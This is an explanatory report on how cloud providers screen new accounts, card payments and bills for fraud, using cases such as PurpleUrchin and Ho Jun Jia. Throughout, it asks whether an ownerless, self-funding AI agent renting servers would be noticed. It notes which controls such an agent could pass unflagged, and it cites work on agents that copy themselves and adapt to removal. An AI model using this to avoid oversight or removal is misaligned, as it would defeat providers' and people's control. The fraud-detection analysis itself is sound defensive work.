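# How cloud providers screen new accounts, payments and bills for fraud, and whether an AI agent that pays would be noticed

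## What a cloud provider risks when it opens an account

Cloud providers rent out processors, storage and software over the internet. A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud opens an account on a web page, picks a machine from a list and has it running a few minutes later. The customer usually never speaks to anyone at the provider, and often pays only after using the service. Some customers pay with other people's cards, and some never intend to pay. Providers therefore check new accounts, score payments for risk, limit how much a new customer may rent and watch for bills that rise suddenly.

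Cloud providers built these controls with human customers in mind. Researchers now describe another kind of customer, an AI agent that earns its own money and rents its own servers with no person controlling it. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks through other software. Whether a provider would notice such a customer if it paid its bills depends on what the controls measure, which in turn depends on how providers lose money.

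### From signup to first invoice

Suppose a freelance programmer opens an AWS account in early March to host a client's website. Under the customer agreement that AWS updated in June 2026, the programmer needs a valid email address and a valid form of payment. The programmer enters a card number and a billing address, which must match the one the bank has on file. According to the AWS setup guide, the programmer then confirms a phone number, either with a code sent by text or by taking an automated call and entering a code shown on the screen. AWS also sends a $1 charge to the card for approval, to check that the card is valid and hasn't been reported lost or stolen. It does not normally collect the dollar, and the entry usually disappears within three to five business days.

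Even that one dollar involves five parties. *Chargebacks* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan, 2016), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, lists them in its account of card disputes. The programmer is the cardholder, and AWS is the merchant. The issuer is the bank or company that gave the programmer the card. The acquirer is the merchant's bank, or a processor acting for it. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the banks and sets the rules.

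An authorization is the issuer's real-time answer that a card is valid and may be charged. According to the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work*, in an ordinary purchase the merchant's processor sends the amount and card details across the network, and the issuer checks whether the customer has enough funds or credit, then approves or declines the charge. The money moves later, at settlement, when the processor collects from the issuer and pays the merchant.

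While the website runs through March, only AWS is at risk, because it has supplied computing and has not yet been paid. In early April, AWS totals the month's charges and bills the card. If the issuer declines the payment, AWS is left with an unpaid bill. If the issuer approves it and the payment settles, part of the risk moves to the issuer, which has paid AWS and now waits for the programmer to pay the card statement. The acquirer would lose money only if it had to return the payment and could not recover it from the merchant, which is unlikely with a merchant of Amazon's size. The network seldom loses anything on a single payment.

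If the card belonged to somebody else, the real cardholder may notice the charge on a statement and dispute it. A cardholder who never notices pays the bill. After a dispute, the issuer decides whether the card network's rules allow a chargeback, which reverses the payment. If they don't, the issuer usually absorbs the loss. A chargeback goes through the network to the acquirer, which takes the money back out of the merchant's account. The merchant can accept this or send evidence in reply, and if the two sides still disagree, the network decides who pays.

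An online merchant is in a weak position in that argument because it never saw the card or the person. Merchants are generally liable for this "card-not-present" fraud, as Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas wrote in 2018. One exception is a purchase in which the cardholder passes an extra check known as 3D Secure, after which the issuer is generally liable. Without that check, the merchant can still lose the money months after the issuer authorizes the payment.

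Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan found that in the year to September 2014, chargebacks on Visa and MasterCard payments in their US sample came to 6.5 basis points of sales by value, or $6.50 in every $10,000. This average includes physical shops, where rates were much lower than online. Merchants bore some 70 to 80 percent of the chargebacks, and fraud was the stated reason for about half. Using more recent debit-card data, *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) found that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, merchants' losses to remote fraud rose by 1.1 basis points between 2021 and 2023, while issuers' losses fell slightly.

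### Why postpaid computing is a loan

Under postpaid billing, the provider extends credit because the customer uses the service before paying. According to Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle*, a new self-service account on threshold billing starts with a payment threshold of, for example, $100. Google charges the card whenever the balance reaches the threshold, and also on the first of each month. When an account in good standing reaches its threshold, Google raises it automatically, perhaps several times. The threshold doesn't cap the debt, because billing lags behind use, and an account that runs up costs very quickly can owe more than the threshold by the time Google charges it. Customers on invoiced billing have longer to pay. Google sends the invoice by the fifth business day of the following month, and with thirty days to pay, the earliest use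 on it can stay unpaid for more than two months.

A cloud provider doesn't ask about a new customer's income, although a bank usually does before lending to a stranger. It also can't repossess what it supplied, as a car lender can, because an hour of processor time is gone once the customer has used it, and the customer keeps whatever the machine produced in that hour.

A thief can turn stolen computing into money. Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. Mining earns coins by running the calculations that maintain a currency's ledger. A federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced Parks in August 2025 to a year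 and a day in prison. A paying customer would have lost about $2.5 million, but Parks made money because the providers bore the cost. Computing therefore attracts fraud even when the thief can recover less than thirty cents on the dollar. A thief can also resell access to the machines, which the AWS agreement forbids.

With prepaid billing, the customer deposits money first, and service stops when it runs out. Google makes this the default for new users of its Gemini API, through which software sends requests to Google's language models. When the credit reaches zero, all the customer's access keys on that billing account stop working. The customer can still end up owing a small amount, because here too the deduction may lag behind the use. Prepayment protects the provider against customers who won't pay, but it protects less against stolen cards, because the cardholder can dispute a purchase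 of credit as easily as any other purchase.

### Four kinds of loss

Using a stolen card is the clearest example of third-party fraud, which is the use of someone else's card or identity without permission. To catch stolen cards, the provider runs an authorization and an address match at signup, and afterwards uses a risk score, which estimates how likely a signup or payment is to end in loss.

Unpaid bills are usually first-party fraud, in which customers abuse the service under their own details, though some result from misfortune, such as the failure of a small company. Parks opened many accounts using various names and email addresses, including those of two real companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, and told one provider that he was building an online training business for 10,000 students. Checking his card against a list of stolen ones would not have exposed that story.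 Microsoft's *Nonpayment, fraud, and misuse*, written for companies that resell its cloud, uses "theft of service" for the conduct of any customer who never means to pay, whether they use stolen cards, give false billing information or default. Because intention is hard to observe at signup, providers limit how much debt a customer can build up, using quotas (the most of a resource an account may run at once), spending limits, earlier billing for doubtful accounts and prepayment.

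Customers can also commit first-party fraud by disputing a charge they authorized. *New account fraud*, by the payments company Stripe, calls this chargeback fraud. The merchant receives a dispute, much as it would if the card were stolen, although the customer's details are genuine.

One person can open hundreds of accounts to claim the free trial a provider offers each new customer. This uses up the provider's computing without involving any payment. Security researchers call the practice freejacking. Cloud Security Alliance's *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions* describes a group, PurpleUrchin, that regularly rotated accounts across services that build and test software, and reports that such abuse had already led many of these services to change their free trials. The main defence is checks at signup, especially those that link accounts sharing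 a device, a card or an address.

Hijacked accounts belong to honest customers. A thief gets hold of a password or an access key and rents machines on the victim's account, which has a good payment history. Screening at signup can't catch this, because the person who signed up was genuine. The provider has to look for a billing anomaly, which is spending that departs from what the account's history predicts, and rely on the customer to read the alert. Who bears the loss depends partly on the contract and partly on goodwill. AWS holds customers responsible for activity on their accounts whether or not they authorized it, except where AWS's own breach caused it. Microsoft holds its resellers liable for fraud by or against their customers, but may grant a one-time credit after a first verified compromise.

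| Kind of loss | Whose details are on the account | What usually reveals it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card | Another person's | A dispute and chargeback | Card and address checks, risk scores |
| Unpaid bill | The customer's own, or partly invented | A declined charge or overdue balance | Quotas, spending limits, early billing, prepayment |
| Repeated free trials | Varied or invented | Links between supposedly separate accounts | Signup checks |
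| Hijacked account | An honest customer's | An unusual bill or the customer's complaint | Billing alerts, anomaly detection |

The same offender can fit more than one row. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that PurpleUrchin also opened accounts with falsified or possibly stolen cards and left the bills unpaid. One of the largest unpaid balances the team found was only $190, so the group depended on having many accounts.

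Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, relied on a few very large accounts. In late 2017 Ho impersonated Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video-game company Riot Games, and used Merrill's card details to obtain US$5.4 million of computing from AWS and Google, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024). The 2019 US indictment, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, summarized it in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, alleged that Ho persuaded providers to grant more capacity and defer billing, and was briefly among AWS's largest customers by data usage. Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. AWS suspended the account in January 2018, after repeated emails asking "Merrill" for payment had failed. Ho later pleaded guilty in Singapore and received a ten-year sentence. Because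 an unpaid bill led to the suspension, this case doesn't show what AWS would have done about an impostor who paid in full.

### The customer that pays

In the rest of this report, an ownerless agent is an AI agent that runs and pays for itself with no person or company answerable for it. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*, a draft technical memo (Morrison, 2026), similarly tests whether an agent has no human or organization "at the root of its delegation chain". If it has none, tracing the agent's instructions back to their source leads only to software.

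Most agents that spend money, however, have an owner who remains answerable for them. *Cloudflare дала ИИ-агентам кошельки* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare has given agents wallets from which they spend stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency) on their owners' behalf. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, an agent tasked with scanning a hobbyist network started five large AWS servers and ran up $6,531 in a day. Because the agent had an operator, AWS had someone to bill and negotiate with. The operator appealed for donations, and AWS cut the bill to $1,894.

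Paying one's own way is also a separate matter from having no owner. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the language model, outside tools, rented servers, payment fees, and failed attempts. An agent can satisfy this condition while a person holds its keys and takes the profit. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) starts from that arrangement and covers what happens when the person dies, which can leave the agent without an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that ownership can be deliberately hidden behind anonymous companies or decentralized networks. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of an automated newsletter whose ownership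 records are lost but which keeps publishing and making payments. Fagan would let the law award such software to whoever first takes control of it, which requires someone to notice the software.

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, but called such agents a near-term possibility. They meant an agent that can fund itself, copy itself between hosts and adapt when providers try to remove it. In December 2026, the Ukrainian article *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026) suggested that the need to find and pay for computing power might slow the spread of rogue agents. In Qu and colleagues' scheme, an agent that funds itself but cannot yet copy itself still depends on a particular host or account. If the provider has a reason to investigate, it can close that account, which can disable the agent however much money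 it has.

Payment trouble is one such reason. Google Cloud's *Split charging cycles for online billing accounts* lists a delinquent balance, a declined payment and an invalid payment method as examples of problems that may lead to suspension. Suppose an ownerless agent rents servers with a working payment method. It hasn't stolen a card, hijacked an account or claimed a free trial twice. Every bill clears, and no cardholder disputes a charge. Would any of the provider's controls produce a signal, and would that signal distinguish the agent from an ordinary customer in good standing?

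## Checks at signup and on repeated free trials

Even a customer that intends to pay has to open an account, so a provider can first notice an ownerless agent at signup, before there is a bill. At that point the provider has only an email address, a phone number, a card, a stated name and address, and the technical details that a browser sends to any website. From these it tries to work out whether the applicant is using someone else's details or has already signed up under another name.

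### From the email address to the decision

A confirmation email proves only that the applicant can read mail sent to the address, so providers also examine the address itself. Stripe's merchant guide *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* lists warning signs such as throwaway mail domains, many signups from one little-known domain, and addresses that follow a common naming pattern. The age of a mailbox would also help, but the large mail services keep it private. According to Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products*, specialized tools estimate it from the date an address first appeared in large databases. An honest person who opens a new mailbox for a new project looks riskier by this measure.

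The phone check ties the signup to a number the applicant can answer. Providers can look up which carrier issued the number, which is useful because people who open accounts in bulk often use cheap internet phone numbers. They can also count how often the same number is used. Google's *Verify your account* says that Google limits how many accounts each number can create or verify. It suggests that people who reach the limit use a friend's or relative's number, which can make two honest people's accounts look as though they belong to one person.

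A signup page can also collect a device fingerprint, a set of browser and hardware attributes such as the installed fonts and how the machine draws a test image. The fingerprint usually stays the same when someone returns with a new email address, so it is one of the stronger signs that two accounts have the same user. A match isn't proof, because people can forge fingerprints, and identically configured computers in a school laboratory can have the same one.

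The network address shows roughly where the connection comes from and who operates the network. Many signups from one address in a short time suggest a script, and so does an address in a data centre, since people usually connect from homes, offices and phones. An agent running on a rented server would normally connect from a data centre, so this is one of the few signup signals that might flag it. It could also flag an employee whose company sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from a different address.

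Software can record how the applicant moves the mouse, how fast they type and how long they pause between fields. A program may fill in the form much faster than a person could, or open accounts at exact intervals. Many sites add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. At best, these checks show that software filled in the form, but not whether a person is responsible for the software.

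The provider compares the stated name and address with the card issuer's records and with other accounts. Ten customers whose names differ by one letter are probably one customer. This comparison has become less useful. In Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, a conference talk from April 2026, the Stripe product manager Samuel Bakouch said that abusers now use AI to generate convincing signup details, so gibberish email addresses and inconsistent names no longer give them away. Bakouch's further claim that generative AI had made all signals obsolete is an overstatement, because the product Bakouch was presenting still scores device, email and identity data.

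Google Cloud's troubleshooting page for failed signups shows which of these checks one large provider uses. The billing address, name and contact details must exactly match the card issuer's records. The card must allow international and automatic recurring payments, and Google may refuse some kinds, including prepaid and virtual cards. Applicants must first clear any unpaid balance on their other Google accounts. Google also analyzes what it calls "network hygiene and browser signals", and tells applicants to turn off VPNs and proxies and to try again in a private browsing window or without extensions such as ad blockers. The listed checks all concern the payment, old debts or the connection, not who or what will run the account afterwards.

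The provider then decides whether to accept the applicant, ask for more evidence or refuse. Stripe advises merchants to accept low-risk applicants without extra checks and to add a step for those with moderate scores, such as verifying a phone number from a real mobile carrier. For high scores, it recommends opening the account but withholding whatever an abuser would want, such as trial credit, until the customer has behaved normally for a while. This delays an honest customer by a few days but forces someone running hundreds of accounts to maintain them all without any return.

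Providers run these checks only once. A person can open an account and later leave its software running with nobody in charge, as in Fagan's example of the newsletter whose ownership records are lost. The provider then has no new signup to screen.

### Linking accounts that share details

A careful abuser gives every account its own name and email address, so each looks acceptable by itself. Providers therefore compare accounts with one another. A simple version of the method has four steps:

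1. The provider treats each account as a node, a point in a network.
2. It draws an edge, or line, between any two accounts that share an attribute, and gives the edge a weight that depends on what they share.
3. It removes edges whose weight falls below a threshold.
4. It looks for dense clusters, which are groups in which most of the possible edges exist, and flags the accounts in them.

The weights matter because thousands of strangers may share a network address, while few share a card. A provider can estimate the weights from past cases by measuring how much more often accounts under common control share an attribute than unrelated accounts do.

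Suppose a provider gets five new accounts in one afternoon and gives 4 points for a shared device, 4 for a shared card, 3 for a shared phone number and 1 for a shared network address.

| Account | Device | Card | Phone | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Laptop 1 | Card 1 | Phone 1 | Campus |
| B | Laptop 1 | Card 2 | Phone 2 | Campus |
| C | Laptop 1 | Card 1 | Phone 2 | Home |
| D | Laptop 2 | Card 3 | Phone 3 | Campus |
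| E | Server 1 | Card 4 | Phone 4 | Data centre |

A and B share a laptop and a network, so their edge weighs 4 + 1 = 5. A and C share a laptop and a card, which gives 8, and B and C share a laptop and a phone, which gives 7. D shares only the campus network with A and B, so each of those edges weighs 1. E shares nothing with anyone.

A threshold of 4 removes D's edges but keeps all three possible edges among A, B and C, so the provider flags those three accounts as a cluster. Without the threshold, D, a student, would also have come under suspicion for using the university's network. The cluster shows only shared use, so A, B and C may be one person collecting three free trials or a family with one laptop. If the provider later confirms that A is abusive, it can follow the edges to B and C and review them.

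Account E could be an ownerless agent with a single account. Its data-centre address might raise its risk score when the account is checked alone, but it looks the least suspicious of the five when the provider checks for links between accounts. Checking for links would become useful if such an agent opened many accounts, for example to copy itself, and reused a card or phone number between them.

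WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, has used linking on a very large scale. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) reports that, among WeChat registrations already labelled as fake or genuine, fake accounts tended to register in synchronized and abnormal ways. The paper's system, Ianus, measures both synchronization and abnormality for each pair of accounts, then builds a graph in which fake accounts connect densely with one another, while a genuine user has few or no connections. WeChat ran Ianus daily on new registrations.

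Ianus flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts, with an average precision above 96 percent. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, which WeChat's own security team judged by hand. At 96 percent, 384,000 of the 400,000 would be fake and 16,000 genuine. Precision doesn't count the fake accounts a system misses, so these figures don't show how many got through. They also date from before abusers could use a language model to generate convincing personal details, although Ianus looked for relations between accounts, which are harder to disguise than a name.

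Later research on social networks has mostly used evidence that a cloud provider lacks. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) describes PreAttacK, a method tested on Facebook that classifies a new account by the people it first sends friend requests to, before any of them answer. Its classification is stable before the median new fake account has made a friend. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, a 2025 survey by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, explains that friendships are useful evidence because someone running a fake account can invent its profile but can't make real people accept its requests. Customers don't need other users' acceptance to rent a server, so a cloud provider has to rely on registration details and, later, on what the customer does.

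Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan also warn that researchers rarely know for certain which accounts are fake. Some studies count every account that later disappears as fake and every account that remains as real. This mislabels honest people who close their accounts and skilled impostors who keep theirs for years.

### What a phone check costs an abuser

A phone check works partly by making accounts more expensive to open, because each number costs money to obtain. Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, measured that cost by buying from bulk account sellers. In a ten-month study, they bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse.

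The slides *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* report that sellers asked $85 to $500 per thousand phone-verified Google accounts. A thousand Yahoo accounts cost $8 at the time. The phone requirement made an account 10 to 100 times as expensive, while other defences added little. Google had shown a CAPTCHA in 56 percent of the abusive registrations, and the abusers solved it 96 percent of the time, probably by hiring people to do it. Google disabled 68 percent of the first 2,217 purchased accounts within a month.

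The price also showed when the defence was failing. It fell by 30 to 40 percent as sellers found a supply of free internet telephone numbers, and recovered after Google restricted numbers from the carriers that abusers used most. Google couldn't refuse everyone on those carriers, because 41 percent of the accounts at the most abused one were good, as were at least 91 percent at each of the next seven. Google limited many of the suspect numbers to one account each, which barely inconveniences an honest customer.

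More recent prices come from a University of Cambridge index, introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). It tracks what sellers charge for a single text to verify an account on each of more than 500 platforms. According to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average over the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buying one requires photo identification. These prices aren't directly comparable with those of 2014, because they are for one text message rather than a finished account. The text may also fail to verify the account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 percent with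 another.

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". That is true for many purposes, but whether 26 cents deters anyone depends on how much money an account can make. Because the charge applies per account, it adds up for someone who needs 10,000 accounts but hardly affects a customer who needs one, whether that customer is a programmer or an ownerless agent.

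### Free trials as a target

PurpleUrchin, the group that rotated accounts to mine cryptocurrency on free computing, shows how little each account can earn. According to Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, the group created more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku, a service that runs developers' applications. At its peak in November 2022, it was opening three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, where programmers store and test code, which is more than 4,000 a day even at the lower rate.

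In an October 2022 report that the Cloud Security Alliance later republished, the security company Sysdig estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month and that the group would have to use about $103,000 of GitHub's computing to earn $137. Those figures imply nearly 7,000 accounts, each used for a month and earning about two cents. A phone check costing the group 26 cents per account would have made the scheme lose money. Sysdig valued the computing at the price a customer would pay, so GitHub's own costs were probably lower.

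Heroku had already announced, in August 2022, that it would end its free plans from 28 November. It said its teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on managing fraud and abuse. It didn't name any group, so the announcement doesn't show how much PurpleUrchin was to blame. After the change, running an application with a standard database cost at least $16 a month, $7 for the application and $9 for the database. Students and teachers had used the free plans for years, according to RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022). Heroku promised a separate programme for students and nonprofits, but most honest hobbyists lost their free service even though no check had wrongly flagged them.

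A trial of an AI service is worth more to an abuser than a few hours of mining, because the abuser can resell access to the language model. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. In its first two months, Stripe's new trial control blocked more than 550,000 high-risk trials at four fast-growing AI businesses and, by Stripe's estimate, saved them $4.4 million in computing costs. That is $8 a trial, about 30 times the average price of a US verification text. An abuser who resold the access for a tenth of what it cost the provider would still make money after paying for the text.

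Stripe's other figures are broadly consistent with this but vary. Bakouch wrote in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that more than one in six signups at AI companies had links to multi-account abuse. Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* gives the same fraction for attempted signups by a "bad actor", a broader category. In the April talk, Bakouch said 14 percent of new accounts were suspected of multi-account abuse. Emily Sands, who leads Stripe's data work, put the share at about 7 percent in Every's interview *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*. Estimates of growth also vary. Sands said trial abuse had quadrupled in six months, while Subscription Insider reports Stripe as saying it had more than doubled. Different definitions and dates may explain some of the variation, and part of the 6.2-fold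 rise may come from more businesses offering trials or from models detecting more of the abuse.

Stripe also sells a fraud-detection product, Radar. Stripe's *Updates to Radar pricing (January 2027)* says merchants will pay standard prices for it unless they switch to a free basic version. Merchants have more reason to keep paying if they believe that one signup in six is bad.

The behaviour of Stripe's customers is better evidence that the problem is real, because they gave something up to deal with it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used to offer a generous trial without asking for a card. Jacob Witt, a product manager there, said in Stripe's talk that the cost of running the model for trial users had approached, and perhaps exceeded, the cost for some groups of paying customers. Cursor began to require a card and later removed trials, leaving a free plan that covers a few requests.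 Bakouch described an unnamed AI company where one user had created more than 86,000 accounts without making a legitimate payment.

An ownerless agent that pays from the start should not appear in any of these counts. It might appear if it collected free trials to save money, and the provider would then treat it like any other trial abuser.

### How many flagged customers are honest

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 signups in a month, and 5 percent of them are fraudulent. Its check catches 80 percent of the fraudulent signups and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones. The check then catches 4,000 fraudulent signups, misses 1,000, and flags 1,900 honest ones. Nearly one in three of the 5,900 flagged applicants is honest, even though the check flags only 2 percent of honest applicants.

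In general, if p is the share of signups that are bad, s the share of bad signups that the check catches and f the share of good signups that it wrongly flags, then

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Precision depends heavily on p, which the provider doesn't control. The same check, with s at 80 percent and f at 2 percent, gives very different results as p changes:

| Share of signups that are bad | Bad signups caught, per 100,000 | Good signups flagged, per 100,000 | Precision |
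|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 1,980 | 29% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,900 | 68% |
| One in six | 13,333 | 1,667 | 89% |
| 40% | 32,000 | 1,200 | 96% |

The bottom row is close to WeChat's situation, where some 38 percent of new accounts were both fake and flagged. Ianus may have achieved such high precision partly because so many of the new accounts were fake. A cloud provider with mostly honest applicants couldn't expect 96 percent precision from an equally good system.

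The table also helps interpret Stripe's claims. Lin and Wang say their model predicts trial abuse with 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy usually means the share of all judgments that are right, so if 5 percent of signups are bad, a provider could reach 95 percent accuracy by approving everyone. In the April talk, Bakouch claimed 95 percent precision, which is a more useful figure but would be lower at a business with less abuse.

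A signup check for ownerless agents would have the same problem with false alarms, but to an extreme degree. If one signup in 100,000 came from such an agent, a check with the same error rates would have a four-in-five chance of catching it, but would also flag about 2,000 other customers.

Whether the provider should refuse the people it flags depends on what each mistake costs. In the 5 percent case, if each bad signup would cost $8, the average in Stripe's estimate, refusing 4,000 of them saves $32,000. If all 1,900 honest applicants who are refused go elsewhere, the provider comes out ahead only if an honest signup is worth less than about $17 to it. A provider that bills in arrears can lose thousands of dollars on one bad account, which makes refusal easier to justify.

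Asking applicants for more evidence often loses fewer honest customers than refusing them. If a provider would otherwise refuse 1,900 honest applicants, and nine in ten of them complete an extra check, it loses only 190. In its guide to trials, Stripe gives the example of a merchant that scores 8 percent of signups as high-risk and asks only those for phone verification. Stripe recommends that merchants first watch the signals for two to four weeks without acting on them, to see how many customers each control would affect.

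### Refusals and appeals

A provider's refusal can baffle honest applicants. In *Repeated OR_BACR2_44 error during GCP free trial billing activation*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ahmed described trying for several months to activate a Google Cloud trial for a student project. Google's support staff replied that they were "unable to provide any further details regarding this decision". They later suggested trying again, but the same error appeared. Ahmed offered to send identification, payment information or proof of study, and asked where to submit it. Someone on the forum suggested a different browser, device or card, and noted that users had reported the error as early as 2021.

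One post can't show how often Google refuses honest people, and outsiders can't check whether Google had a good reason in this case. But the difficulty Ahmed describes fits Google Cloud's own instructions. The troubleshooting page lists things for applicants to correct before they try signing up again. It mentions no appeal or way to send evidence to a person, so it offers no further step for someone whose card, address and connection are already in order.

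Providers have a reason to be vague, because a precise explanation would also tell an abuser what to change. They could still have a person review the case without explaining the original decision. Stripe advises merchants choosing fraud software to ask whether it includes tools for reviewing flagged accounts and handling appeals, and how often it wrongly flags or refuses legitimate customers, broken down by type of user. This advice suggests that some merchants buy systems without such tools.

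Abusers can appeal too. Witt recalled that when Cursor closed a billing loophole, its forum filled for two days with convincing complaints of unfair treatment. The company almost reversed the change, but then looked at what a user would have had to do to be affected so often and concluded that bots had written many of the complaints.

A reviewer therefore needs evidence that is harder to produce than a convincing explanation. Ahmed could offer an identity document and confirmation from a university. If a provider refused an ownerless agent because of its data-centre address, the agent would have no identity document of its own to send and no owner to vouch for it.

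## Scoring card payments and learning from chargebacks

The card is the only signup detail that a provider can check immediately with a company that already deals with the customer. That company, the card issuer, knows the cardholder's address, credit limit and earlier purchases. The provider combines the issuer's answer with its own score to decide whether to take the payment. Weeks or months later, the provider learns from disputes and unpaid bills whether it decided well.

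### From card entry to settlement

When the freelance programmer opens an AWS account in March, the $1 authorization can include the card's security code and the programmer's postal code and street address. According to Stripe's *Card verification checks*, a merchant can send these details with a payment, and the issuer compares them with its own records. A wrong security code or postal code can indicate fraud, since a thief may have the card number without knowing these details.

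Moov's *How can I avoid declines and chargebacks?*, a payment company's guidance for merchants, explains that an issuer can approve a charge even when the address doesn't match or the issuer can't check it. An approval shows only that the card had funds available at that moment, so the merchant has to read the address result separately and decide whether to go ahead.

When AWS charges the card in April for a month of computing, the programmer isn't there to type in a security code. The charge is like a subscription renewal, and WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, notes that renewals skip the code check. Some card issuers never check the code. The provider therefore has better evidence about the card when it charges a dollar at signup than when it later charges a large bill.

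Issuers also run their own fraud models. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 45 papers published between 2009 and 2020. Many of the methods build a profile of the cardholder's normal spending and look for departures from it, because honest behaviour is easier to describe than fraud that keeps changing. An issuer is well placed to do this because it sees every purchase on the card. If an ownerless agent used a card only to rent servers, at a similar cost each month, the issuer would see a very regular profile.

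A merchant that wants more assurance can use 3D Secure. Clover's *3D Secure deep dive* gives the order of events:

1. The merchant's 3D Secure service sends the transaction data to the issuer and asks it to authenticate the cardholder.
2. The issuer decides whether to approve the request silently or to challenge the cardholder.
3. The issuer sends the result to the merchant.
4. The merchant submits the payment for authorization, with the result attached.

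In the silent version, the customer may see only a loading symbol, as Stripe's *Authenticate with 3D Secure* shows. In a challenge, the issuer asks the cardholder to confirm the purchase, for example in the bank's app. Either way, the issuer normally becomes liable for fraud disputes, while the merchant remains liable for other disputes, such as a complaint that the service never worked.

This shift of liability helps a cloud provider less than it helps a shop. According to Stripe's *Liability shift with frictionless flow for 3D Secure v2 (3DS2)*, a merchant can ask the issuer to exempt a charge that the merchant initiates, but it then keeps the liability. Monthly cloud bills are charges of this kind, so a provider that authenticated the programmer in March could still bear the loss on the April bill. Authentication also shows only that someone with access to the cardholder's phone or bank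 account approved the card, not who will later control the software that incurs the charges.

A cardholder can still dispute a payment after it settles. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, reports that disputes and confirmed fraud take 30 to 120 days to show up. Stripe's *How dispute prevention works* describes a Visa rule called Compelling Evidence 3.0 that lets a merchant send the issuer data about the same cardholder's earlier successful payments. If that evidence qualifies, the issuer must stop the cardholder from filing the dispute.

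### How a model scores a payment

Stripe has described Radar's payment model in some detail. Large cloud providers also have to judge whether a payment is fraudulent, though they may weigh the evidence differently. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, a 2023 account by the engineer Ryan Drapeau, Radar examines more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in less than a tenth of a second.

Engineers call these characteristics features. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk from about 2018, Manapat gave three examples from Stripe: whether the customer's network address is in the country that issued the card, whether the address belongs to an anonymizing service, and how many times issuers declined the card in the past day. The last measures velocity. Drapeau adds the number of cards previously used from one network address, and whether the cardholder's name fits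 the email address. Stripe can calculate many features across all its merchants, so a card that is new to one merchant may already have a history.

Stripe began with logistic regression, a simple method that shows how features become a probability. The model adds up a starting value and a weight for each feature that is present, then converts the total z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

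Suppose the starting value is −6.9, which corresponds to one fraudulent payment in 1,000, roughly the rate Drapeau gives for Stripe. Using weights invented for this example, the model adds 1.5 if the card and the connection come from different countries, 1.3 if the connection uses an anonymizing service, and 2.9 if issuers have declined the card several times in the past day.

| Payment | Total (z) | Probability of fraud |
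|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| Different country, anonymizing service | −4.1 | 1.6% |
| The same, with several recent declines | −1.2 | 23% |

A programmer working abroad through a VPN would fall in the middle row and have 16 times the ordinary risk, but would still almost certainly be honest. In a real system, training software sets the weights by adjusting them until the probabilities fit the outcomes of past payments as closely as possible.

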